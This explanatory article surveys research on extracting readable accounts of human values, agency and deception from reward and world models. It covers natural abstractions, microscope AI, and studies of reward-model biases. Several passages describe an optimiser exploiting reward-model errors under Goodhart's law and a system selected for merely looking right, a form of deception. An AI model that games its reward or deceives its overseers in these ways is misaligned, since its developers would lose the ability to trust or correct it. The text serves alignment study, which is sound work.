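# Extracting explicit accounts of human values or agency from trained reward and world models

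## What extraction is meant to achieve

Some trained neural networks predict human judgements better than any written theory does. For example, they can predict which of two answers to a question people will pick. The knowledge behind these predictions is stored in billions of numerical weights, where nobody can read it. Extraction is the attempt to turn that knowledge into an explicit account, a written or mathematical statement that people can read, apply and criticise without running the network. Researchers would like such accounts of what people value, what an agent is and what deception is.

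The attempt draws on two sorts of trained system, reward models and world models.

### Reward models and world models

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score. (Some researchers call it a preference model.) Nobody tells the network which number is right. People look at two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and training then looks for scores that would explain their choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

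P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives about 95 per cent.

For every recorded choice, the training program calculates how probable that choice was under the current scores and applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.13 if the response the person preferred scores two points above its rival, and about 2.13 if it scores two points below. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on differences in score. Adding a hundred points to the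 score of every response to a given prompt would therefore leave all the predicted choices the same, so anyone trying to extract values from the model can't treat a raw score as a measure of how good a response is.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one way to build a reward model. The developers started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, put a linear predictor on top of its last hidden layer to produce the score, and trained the result on pairs of responses that people had compared. One pass through the data worked better than several. A reward model is thus mostly a language model with a small addition, and much of what it can use to judge a response was there before it was trained on any comparisons. The pretrained language model that developers start from is called the base model.

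Developers then use the scores to train a chatbot. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the general procedure as a loop: collect comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, fit the reward model to them, train the system to earn higher scores, and repeat. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A chatbot trained only to maximise its score can start to behave strangely, so the objective normally discourages large changes from the starting model. The method is also used for image generators, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives their objective as the average score minus a penalty that grows as the system's distribution of outputs moves away from that of the model it started as.

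*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels, unlike the labels in a mathematical dataset, are not ground truth (an independently known correct answer). Reasonable people disagree about which response is better, and a hurried rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. When raters disagree, the fitted score has to balance their preferences somehow. Standard reward learning can therefore behave like what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a hidden social welfare function. A social welfare function is an economist's rule for combining many people's preferences into one ranking. Whoever deploys the model has adopted such a rule, usually without anyone having seen it.

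A world model, by contrast, is the part of a trained system that represents how the system's environment works and predicts what happens next. In robotics it is often a separate network that takes the present state and a proposed action and returns a forecast of the following state. *RENEW* (2026) shows how separate this job is from specifying what the system should aim for, because it uses people's comparisons to correct a world model's forecasts and not to set the system's aims. The world model is harder to locate in a language model, which learns only to continue text. But people wrote the text, and a network that continues a quarrel or a love letter plausibly must have some representation of what the people in it want and believe.

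### Three old questions

None of the three concepts has an agreed definition, and in each case the obvious first attempt fails.

In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth criticised the obvious way to learn human values, which is to ask people. He said that people do not reliably know what they like, and that someone who names kale salad as a favourite food may be reporting how they wish to appear. People also leave most of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks a powerful system for a rare material does not think to add that it shouldn't cover the Earth in solar panels to power the factory. It is also unsettled what kind of mathematical object human values are, given that people care about things as they themselves conceive them.

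Agency is also hard to define. Traditional models of rational action place the agent outside the environment it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world it reasons about, has to model something that contains it, and consists of parts that can change or conflict. Wentworth met the same difficulty in biology. The bacterium *E. coli* keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar around it rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe the cell as gathering information and pursuing a goal, but their equations contain only concentrations and feedback loops, with no term for a goal.

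Wentworth found a second gap in economics. Certain theorems imply that a trader whom nobody can exploit must behave as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. An ideal financial market cannot be exploited either, but it has no utility function, because the prices at which it will trade depend on how earlier trades distributed wealth among its members. The theorems miss this case because they assume that preferences do not depend on history. Wentworth took this as a sign that the mathematics of ideal agents needs correcting.

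The boundary of deception is hard to draw. Someone who states a falsehood in order to be believed is clearly deceiving. But if developers try many systems and keep the ones that seem to do what they want, they may end up with a system selected for looking right, even though nothing inside it intends to mislead anyone. Wentworth counted this as a kind of deception in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A detector that looks for an intention to mislead would classify such a system as honest.

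### Why a working network is not enough

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth argues against simply using a network that already sorts good answers from bad. He relies on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure standing in for something people want stops tracking it once they optimise hard for the measure. He retells the story of a Soviet nail factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded weight instead. A reward model is a measure of this kind. Its errors may do little harm among ordinary answers, but a training process that searches for high scores will also find answers that score well by mistake.

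Wentworth uses an example from engineering to dispute the usual retort that every measure is imperfect, even a theory on paper. Suppose designers want a device to leak no information by radio. If they ensure only that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, a clever eavesdropper can still recover information from subtler statistics. Ensuring zero *mutual information* would prevent this, because it measures statistical dependence of every kind. Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up under this sort of pressure the "True Name" of a concept, and would like one for values, goals and optimisation.

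Wentworth grants that people sometimes get by without a True Name. Markets and reputations produced decent nails long before economists had a theory of either. But they also failed often and badly, and with a powerful AI system people might not notice the failure until too late. A True Name of human values may also not exist, a possibility Wentworth leaves open. Even then, a rougher explicit account would have some use, because people could argue with its claims, which they can't do with a bare score.

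### Microscope AI

The best-known early proposal for extracting such accounts from networks is "microscope AI". Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI studying the insides of neural networks, had noticed that pictures of what a network has learned teach the viewer about the data as well as the network. He compared them to a telescope, through which one learns something about the telescope but mostly about the stars. Evan Hubinger (2019) turned conversations with Olah into a proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Developers would train a predictive model, look inside it to see what it had learned, and let people act on the findings, instead of building agents that act in the world. Hubinger gives the example of looking inside Google Translate to get the linguistic knowledge that makes its translations possible, rather than using it to translate.

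Applied to a reward model, whose data are human choices, the same instrument would show something about the people who chose.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger reduced the plan to two steps: train a predictor while using transparency tools to check that it does no optimisation of its own, then use the tools to learn what it knows. One problem he raised is that the check assumes a clear distinction between modelling the world and optimising, which may not exist. A world model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" probably has to search for good actions. This is awkward for the study of agency, because the most informative questions are the ones likely to require such a search.

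The other doubts were practical. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, although Hubinger saw room for them where only a few high-level decisions matter and it is practical for a human to make them. Olah also expected networks to become easier to read as they approached human ability, because stronger models form crisper concepts. Beyond that level, he expected them to become harder to read again, because their concepts would stay crisp but become alien. Many AI systems have since passed human level in some field, so this later difficulty is no longer a remote concern.

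Some researchers have become less confident in the full programme. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had given up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of methods it can test on today's models against concrete safety tasks. The more ambitious *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* proposes a process whose output would itself be a symbolic world model, so that nobody would have to decode a network afterwards, and gives an optimistic estimate of three to five years for the work.

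### The argument that the values are already in there

Microscope AI is one way to look inside a model, and *Alignment By Default* gives a reason to expect that human values are there to be found. Wentworth imagines a simulation that follows every molecule in a group of humans. Because it predicts everything they will do, it contains their values, whatever those are, just as the humans do. But someone given the simulation could not identify the values without what he calls the embedding, a specification of which patterns among the molecules are the values. The same is true of any model that predicts the human world well enough, since people and their values are part of what it has to predict. Such a model learns the values in the course of learning to predict, and the hard part is finding them inside it.

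The embedding could be hopelessly complicated. Wentworth then considers trees instead of human values. A molecular simulation of a forest does not directly provide the concept of a tree either, but researchers have found single neurons, or simple directions in activations, that respond to trees in trained neural networks. Something about trained networks makes the embedding simple across many architectures and datasets.

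Wentworth explains this with the natural abstraction hypothesis. As he described it in the AXRP interview, the hypothesis is that a wide range of minds that evolve or train in the same world will converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones humans use, and that they consist of the information about a thing that remains relevant far away from it. The clearest example, from *The Plan − 2025 Update*, which he wrote with David Lorell, is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short while nothing about the starting state helps to predict the gas except its energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to summarise the gas in the same few numbers. Wentworth has a theorem that, in worlds where influence travels only between neighbours, information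 that matters over a long distance must be preserved almost perfectly along the way. He also points out that children learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, although there are astronomically many ways to sort all possible images into apples and the rest. They must therefore already have some idea of what sort of thing gets a word.

All of this is more convincing for gases and apples than for values. In 2020, Wentworth gave about a 70 per cent chance that systems trained to predict will end up with a simple embedding of human values. He put the chance of a well-aligned AI at 10 to 20 per cent if they do, and even that would take some luck. Developers would train the predictor further on human ratings, which would have to be good enough to single out the embedded values but too noisy for the system to learn the quirks of the rating process instead. His overall estimate was roughly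 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Only the 70 per cent matters for extraction, because the other figures concern what a system would end up pursuing.

He later narrowed the claim to the *inputs* to human values, which he was confident are natural abstractions because people care about trees, cars and other people rather than random subsets of atoms. He raised his odds that both this and the hypothesis itself are true to at least 85 per cent. He was much less certain that values themselves are a natural abstraction, since they differ across cultures far more than the concept of a tree does. This is a large concession, because a network could clearly represent everything people care about without clearly representing how they weigh those things against each other, which is the part that moral philosophers argue over.

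A commenter on the 2025 update goes further, objecting that some abstractions depend on the architecture of the mind that uses them. "Love", "humour" and probably "consciousness" may come naturally to humans and not to an AI, and the way human values would develop under reflection may depend just as much on how human minds work. A network trained on human writing does have to predict how people use the word "love", but it might do so using a different concept that agrees with ours on everything people have written so far. Good prediction alone therefore cannot show that a network's concept is the human one, though the objection does not rule out extraction.

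### Using a concept without understanding it

On a rival view, much of this work is unnecessary. If the purpose is a safe AI system, a located concept may be good enough to use as it stands. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes finding the AI's internal concept for what one wants it to aim at, such as human values or the user's intention, and the internal process by which it searches for ways to reach goals. That process is then rewired to aim at the concept, without anyone having to write down what the concept means. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

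The plan assumes natural abstractions and a general search process that will accept a new goal. Commenters disputed the second assumption, and the exchange did not settle it. One argued that efficient problem-solvers rely on shortcuts specific to their goal. For example, a chess engine's stored endgame knowledge would be useless if the engine were rebuilt to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts are specific to the environment and work for any goal in it, and that people at work take on one arbitrary task after another, which looks much like a search with a replaceable goal.

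The first step of the plan requires someone to recognise the right concept, a difficulty that bears directly on extraction. In 2020 Wentworth admitted that researchers might fail to recognise the embedding of human values "even if it were right under our noses", because they do not know what type of thing they are looking for. *The Plan − 2023 Version* adds another reason to worry, quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field. Human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so the concept that best predicts their ratings is a psychological one that includes the mistakes. A network may well contain both a concept of what is good for people and a concept of what people will rate highly, and the two agree on most examples. Picking the right one requires some prior idea of how they differ, which is already part of the theory that retargeting was supposed to make unnecessary.

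Wentworth and Lorell hope that studying trained networks might itself help produce the theory. In what they call the "mind-first prong" of their research, they aim to work out how networks in general come to represent patterns in the world, then look in trained networks to learn what kind of thing those patterns are. In the 2023 version of the plan, Wentworth imagined an instrument for this called a "pragmascope". Its user would train a network on some environment, pick out the internal structures that must match natural abstractions according to theory, and translate them into a human-readable form. Philosophers could then measure what counts as a thing instead of debating it. No such instrument exists. At the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell described the mind-first side as wide open and less well understood than their work on physical systems, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*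 puts the field at between one and ten full-time researchers.

### Finding, describing and having a theory

Much confusion about what extraction has achieved comes from conflating three different accomplishments. Suppose researchers are studying flattery. They might *find* the concept in a reward model, as a direction in its activations that responds to flattering answers and little else. They might *describe* how the model uses the concept, for example by showing that the direction raises the score in casual conversation but lowers it when the user has asked for criticism. Or they might have a *theory* of flattery, a statement of what it is and when it is objectionable, which someone could apply to a dinner party or a foreign court without using a reward model. Researchers could find the direction without knowing how it affects the score. Even a perfect description of its effects might describe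 only how one network scores answers, including the errors it learned from raters.

A theory of this kind has to be readable enough for people to use in new situations. Olah thought that one could in principle translate a whole network into code that humans understand, but that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Such code could be entirely faithful to the network but too long for anyone to use in this way.

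An extracted account also has to predict cases that were not used to build it. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* gives the ordinary scientific standard, which is that a theory fits the observations, stays simple, and is validated by predicting new observations correctly. Wentworth also expects goals, world models and optimisation to fit together if anyone ever defines them correctly, much as force, mass and acceleration do in F = ma. That fit is how Newton could tell he had the right notions of them. For a definition to count as a True Name, Wentworth wants mathematical as well as empirical proof that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

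Finally, the theory must settle conflicts between its own parts. "Be honest" and "be kind" are both readable, and each predicts many human choices, but they can conflict when a friend asks whether his novel is any good. If the theory lists both principles without specifying which gives way, and when, whoever applies it has to decide using a part of human values that the theory leaves out.

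## Examining reward models from outside and inside

A reward model gives a score to any response, however odd, so researchers can study it from outside by choosing responses and comparing their scores. They can also look inside the model for the features that raise or lower a score. Both methods keep revealing scoring patterns that no rater would have endorsed, and it is often hard to tell where these patterns come from.

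### Scoring every one-word answer

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so a researcher can test every possible one-token answer to a question. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) applies this method, called exhaustive token search, to ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of the public leaderboard RewardBench. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, including emoji, scraps of computer code and words in many languages.

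Two models from the same developer gave quite different lists. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, followed by "felicity". It also ranked "sonder" near the top, John Koenig's 2012 coinage for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to words for violence, slurs and profanities, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to broken code. Christian and colleagues suspect that the Gemma-based model's list reflects training for harmlessness and the Llama-based model's reflects training for helpfulness.

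Both bottom lists also contained names for groups of people, "blacks" in one and "homosexuals" in the other. This is probably because such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data, so the word itself comes to lower the score. The results of a gradient-guided search for the worst answers of two or three tokens fit this explanation. "Jews" appeared, next to fragments of code, among the lowest-scoring answers to both the question about the greatest thing and the question about the *worst* thing. A low score on both looks more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all, which Christian and colleagues call linguistic erasure, than a negative rating of the group, which should have made its name score well on the second question. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to avoid the subject.

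The wording of the question also affected how sharply the models' scores separated words by emotional tone. The researchers measured tone using dictionaries of expert ratings. In eight of the ten models, scores for "greatest" separated mildly positive words from very positive ones more sharply than they separated degrees of negative tone. For "worst thing ever", the sensitivity shifted towards negative words on average, but only five models showed this. People similarly attend to the attractions when asked which of two holidays they would prefer, and to the drawbacks when asked which they would cancel. Raters of chatbot responses normally say which one is better and never which is worse, so reward models may be poor at telling bad responses from terrible ones.

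Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the scores for one question were not simply the reverse of the scores for the other. The score seems to mix how good the thing a word names is with how well the word serves as an answer.

Common words also scored higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could account for some of this. After the researchers controlled for emotional tone, the counts were two, five and eight respectively, so the evidence is thin for "best" and fairly firm for "worst". The researchers compare the preference for common words to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, people's tendency to like what they have met before. They suspect that it comes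 from the base model, since tracking how common words are helps a network predict text.

### Comparing the scores with people's choices

If reward models disagree, they cannot all be faithful to the same people, but the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. As an outside standard, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and answer the question "Which do you rank higher?" The site combines the answers into a single ranking using the Elo system from chess. The researchers collected 1,805,124 comparisons by 12,515 users, covering more than 7,000 items, and had the ten models score each item as a candidate for the greatest "thing, person, or concept".

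Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of item pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, with a range from 0.22 to 0.39. Leaving ties aside, a model and the human ranking agreed on about 65 per cent of pairs on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Two reward models had an average τ of 0.55 with each other, or agreement on about 78 per cent of pairs. The models therefore have something in common that the human ranking lacks, but on average two of them still disagree on more than a fifth of pairs.

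People ranked "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh, while the models ranked both at about 320th on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" as the greatest thing, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. "Human sexual activity" was 45th among people and 5,913th among the models, and "Black people" was about 203rd among people and 6,591st among the models. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models ranked it considerably higher.

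The human ranking is a rough standard. Its contributors are self-selected internet users about whom nothing is known and who have no particular reason to answer carefully. Some items have far more data than others. "Evolution" appeared in 3,195 comparisons and the rapper Mac Miller in six. Visitors also saw pictures, which the models did not. "Rank higher" doesn't specify a criterion, so someone who puts gravity above compassion may be thinking of importance rather than goodness. The figure of 0.29 therefore reflects differences in the crowd and the question as well as the models' errors. The crowd is a less likely explanation for the placing of "Black people", because low scores for group names had already appeared in the token search.

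### What the base model contributes

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" might have been peculiar to those two models. In the 2025 data, the choice of base model, taken alone, accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how similarly the models ranked tokens, but the models' leaderboard positions could also explain much of this. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) set out to test the base model's influence properly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

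They first wrote 54 versions of the question. Three adjectives ("best", "greatest", "most good"), three endings ("ever", "in the world", "of all time") and three ways of asking for a single word gave 27 positive versions, and they built 27 negative ones the same way. They then compared how ten leading reward models ranked the words in a validated psychological dictionary of agency and communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

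On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as expected if the models differ in values and not just in familiarity with certain words. The averages differed by about two fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, communion words outnumbered agency words in both groups, by an average of 5 to 0 for Gemma-based models and 3.67 to 2.33 for Llama-based models.

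On the positive questions, a second dictionary, of moral terms, showed that Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity had the same direction on both kinds of question, so they are weaker evidence about values.

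The researchers traced the agency–communion split back to the language models themselves. The probabilities that Gemma and Llama assign to the same words show it too, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the purely pretrained ones. To search for such differences without a dictionary, they used a piece of mathematics from RLHF. In theory, training a base model on a reward r produces a new model whose probabilities are

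π_new(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where π(y|x) is the probability of response y after prompt x, β sets how strongly training follows the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models. Under mild conditions the same step works for any pair of language models, π₁ and π₂, even if nobody made one from the other:

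r(x, y) = c(x) + k · log[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)]

The term c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and k is a positive constant. This "implicit reward" is the one that would turn the first model into the second.

Very unlikely tokens can get misleadingly large log-ratios. Suppose one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, while a real answer that goes from 10 to 50 per cent gets only 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which leaves the real answer with 0.48 and the junk token with almost nothing. To check the weighted score, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". All ten ranked in the score's top ten when the test used the same chat format as the training.

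The weighted score for the change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model ranked "Freedom" first among about 85,000 shared tokens and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings tested of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

To test how much preference training changes, the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings, and scored the tokens at intervals. With about 77,000 human preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then held steady. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, more data made the gap smaller, but largely removing it took about 100,000 pairs or more. A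 reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and its gap with Llama remained after the largest run. Another developer's Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that developer's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

This makes it risky to read a reward model as a record of its raters' values. The raters compared chatbot responses, not candidates for the greatest thing ever, so the model's scores on that question are largely extrapolation and can easily reflect the habits of the base model. Those habits come from human writing, so they reflect people in some way, but the writers were not judging anything for the developers. A researcher could train several base models on the same choices and trust only the results they share. This would catch a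 quirk of Gemma or Llama, but not a bias that all the base models picked up from the same web pages.

### How a score divides into features

A token search shows what a model scores highly but not how it arrives at the score. To learn how, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A mid-sized model has about 4,000 of these per token in a layer. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents far more than 4,000 properties and spreads each one over many numbers.

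A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network used to separate them again. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary that typically holds tens of thousands. It is trained to reproduce the original activations accurately while using few features at once. Afterwards researchers, or more often another language model, read the passages on which a feature is most active and label it with a guess about what those passages have in common.

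Reward models suit this method, because the last step in computing the score is so simple. If h is the final list of activations, the score is r = w·h + b: the program multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. An autoencoder approximates h as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength fᵢ. Putting the sum into the formula for the score gives

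r = Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + constant + error

so that every active feature contributes its strength times a fixed number of points. Take an invented response with three active features:

| Feature | Strength | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 3.0 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| Thanks the user | 2.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Contains a web address | 1.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

With a constant of 0.4, the features account for a score of 2.0. If the model's actual score is 2.3, the remaining 0.3 comes from something the autoencoder missed. *IR³* (2026) calls such a breakdown a scorecard, and trains its autoencoder with an extra penalty for errors that affect the score, to keep the remainder small.

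According to the table, removing the web-address feature would raise the response's score by 1.2 points, enough to increase its chance of being preferred over a rival that started with the same score from 50 to 77 per cent. To test this, researchers use ablation: they set the feature's strength to zero, run the rest of the network on the edited activations, and measure the change in score. At the final layer, the arithmetic practically guarantees the predicted result. But most autoencoders read an earlier layer, and the layers in between can change how the edit affects the score. If the score then rises by only 0.5, the network must be using the feature in some way that the table leaves out.

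### Thanks, apologies and web addresses

An early study of this kind was Logan Riggs's *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The reward model was small by present standards, with about seven billion parameters. It was built on the open language model GPT-J and trained on a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless responses. Jannik Brinkmann trained autoencoders with 32,000 features each on six of its layers. Removing the features one by one would have taken too long, so Riggs estimated the effect of removing each one with a linear approximation, then removed the 300 that looked most important and measured the actual change.

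Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the statement that France's capital is Paris raised its score considerably, as did having the assistant say that it was wrong and the user right. Web addresses lowered the score so much that an answer containing some scored below an unrelated fact about Paris. When "I don't know" was the intended reply, it scored below a joke about the listener's mother.

Removing the matching features moved the scores in the expected direction but usually not far enough. When Riggs removed three features connected with conceding a point, the flattering answer lost only some of its advantage. Removing five features for the parts of a web address did not close that gap either. Features for film titles and famous names had seemed important, but Riggs could not write a prompt that exploited them. The study looked only at the 2,000 pairs, out of about 160,000, on which the model's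 scores differed most. It also found many sensible features, such as one for staying on topic.

One commenter objected that the features seemed very superficial and asked whether the method could see only simple things, or whether preference learning is "really just that dumb". Riggs blamed the model and its data, and would have been surprised to find the same faults in a reward model behind ChatGPT. Another commenter counted web addresses in the training data and found that they appeared only in the rejected response 940 times and only in the preferred response 199 times. The model's penalty on addresses therefore reflected the raters' choices fairly well, but not their reasons. Presumably the raters were rejecting bad or invented links, and the model learned to penalise links in general.

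A more damaging objection was that finding such things doesn't require an autoencoder. One can read the highest-scoring examples, notice that many of them say thank you, add a thank-you to other responses and see whether the score rises. The commenter who raised the objection said people at AI companies already do this. Riggs conceded that his version was a poor way to search a large dataset for unknown biases, but thought it helped once someone suspected one. Editing by hand changes more than one intends. For example, shortening a response may also remove the final full stop, which has its own effect on the score, and features at least show what else has changed.

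Later work gives the objection considerable support. *UNMASK* (2026) recovered known biases about length and formatting from the preference data of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, without looking inside any model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates reading scored examples. It proposes explanations in words for why a reward model scored one response above another, then edits the responses and keeps the explanations that correctly predict how the scores change.

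Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show that features can easily seem more meaningful than they are. They trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations for high-reward and low-reward reasoning, and found a small set of features that separated the two neatly. But a simple classifier based on word counts also separated them fairly well. Ninety-nine per cent of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69 per cent of the low-reward ones. The features mostly tracked whether the solution was finished, and carried little information about the quality of the reasoning.

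### Removing a bias and selecting for safety

Features have a clearer advantage when the aim is to change a reward model. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of identically worded responses, one with headings, bold type and lists and the other in plain text. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, then switched them off in six reward models.

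After the edit, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points on test items where the wrong answer had the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points where the correct answer had the better formatting, and hardly changed where both had the same. This pattern would be expected if the models had been using formatting as a shortcut and the edit removed it. A cruder method, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations from every response, lowered overall accuracy to between 48 and 60 per cent, not far from guessing. However, the edit also replaces the original activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which by itself changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer.

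The study also shows that finding a concept in a model is different from describing how the model uses it. Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in one reward model and switched off the same ones in five others. In a model called Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent on the hard items but fell from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent on the easy ones. All the models contained features for formatting, since they shared a base model, but those features affected the score differently from model to model. The feature labels also need to be read with care, since one feature responded to the asterisks that mark bold type, but the language model that labelled it described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts".

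Sun and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base model. These reproduced the reward models' activations well up to layer 9 of 32 and badly after that. Apparently preference training changes the later layers and leaves the early ones much as they were in the base model. Formatting is simple enough to show up in the first three layers, but a judgement about whether an answer is honest or kind would probably form later, where the borrowed autoencoders are of little use.

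In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training an autoencoder on the reward model itself, three quarters of the way through the network. They looked for features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected responses in safety data, then had GPT-4o rate each feature's relevance to safety, which left 32 features. Human raters gave the same rating as GPT-4o for more than 80 per cent of a sample of 500 features. The researchers used the 32 safety features to score the training pairs. Dropping the lowest-scoring 4 per cent and retraining raised a small reward model's safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 per cent, while dropping the same number at random raised it to only 93.0. They could also lower safety sharply, with little effect on ordinary conversation, by altering pairs chosen using the features.

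The features clearly carry information about safety, but it is less clear what each one means. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the feature was more active in the *preferred* responses, which by Shi and colleagues' reasoning suggests safe behaviour. The feature may respond to the subject of harm, including in responses that explain a refusal. Selecting training data with the feature works either way, but an account of the model's values would be wrong if it took the label at face value.

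### Building the features into the model

If features explain only part of an existing model's score, one remedy is to build a model whose score consists of nothing else. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call theirs SARM. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, using the activations at the ends of sentences, which tend to summarise what the sentence said. They then discarded all the later layers and trained a weight for each feature on ordinary preference data, adjusting the layers below at the same time. The score is exactly

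r = Σ zᵢ wᵢ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. There is no remainder.

The weights mostly have sensible signs. Features for calculations and programming (+0.00080) and ethical considerations (+0.00071) have positive weights, while those for derogatory and offensive content (−0.00083) and harmful advice (−0.00088) have negative ones. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant, scores rose for good answers to safety questions and barely changed elsewhere. The readable design did not reduce accuracy, at least at the largest size. The version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, above every other model in the comparison, including GPT-4.1 at 72.3. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. With a randomly initialised layer in place of the trained autoencoder, the largest version still scored 68.4, so the readable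 features helped, but most of the performance did not depend on them.

SARM's formula is easier to read than its features. Passages that activate the "ethical considerations" feature include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The "derogatory and offensive" feature responds to a mild joke about a German, a Brit and an American in a bar, and to advice to live frugally and move house often. As configured in the paper, the largest version has about 65,000 features, of which 192 are active for any one response. The sum of these 192 loosely labelled terms fully describes how the model scored that response, but it is far from a principle that a person could apply to a new case. SARM is also a new reward model, so it cannot explain the scores of other reward models.

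### When contribution and effect disagree

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, examined two widely used ones, Skywork and ArmoRM. Contrary to the usual assumption, the largest contributions on their scorecards did not matter most. Nadaf measured contributions from the network's own components instead of autoencoder features. Each of the 32 layers has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes the information at each position. Both add their output to a running total, so the final score is exactly the sum of these 64 contributions, what comes from the input, and a constant.

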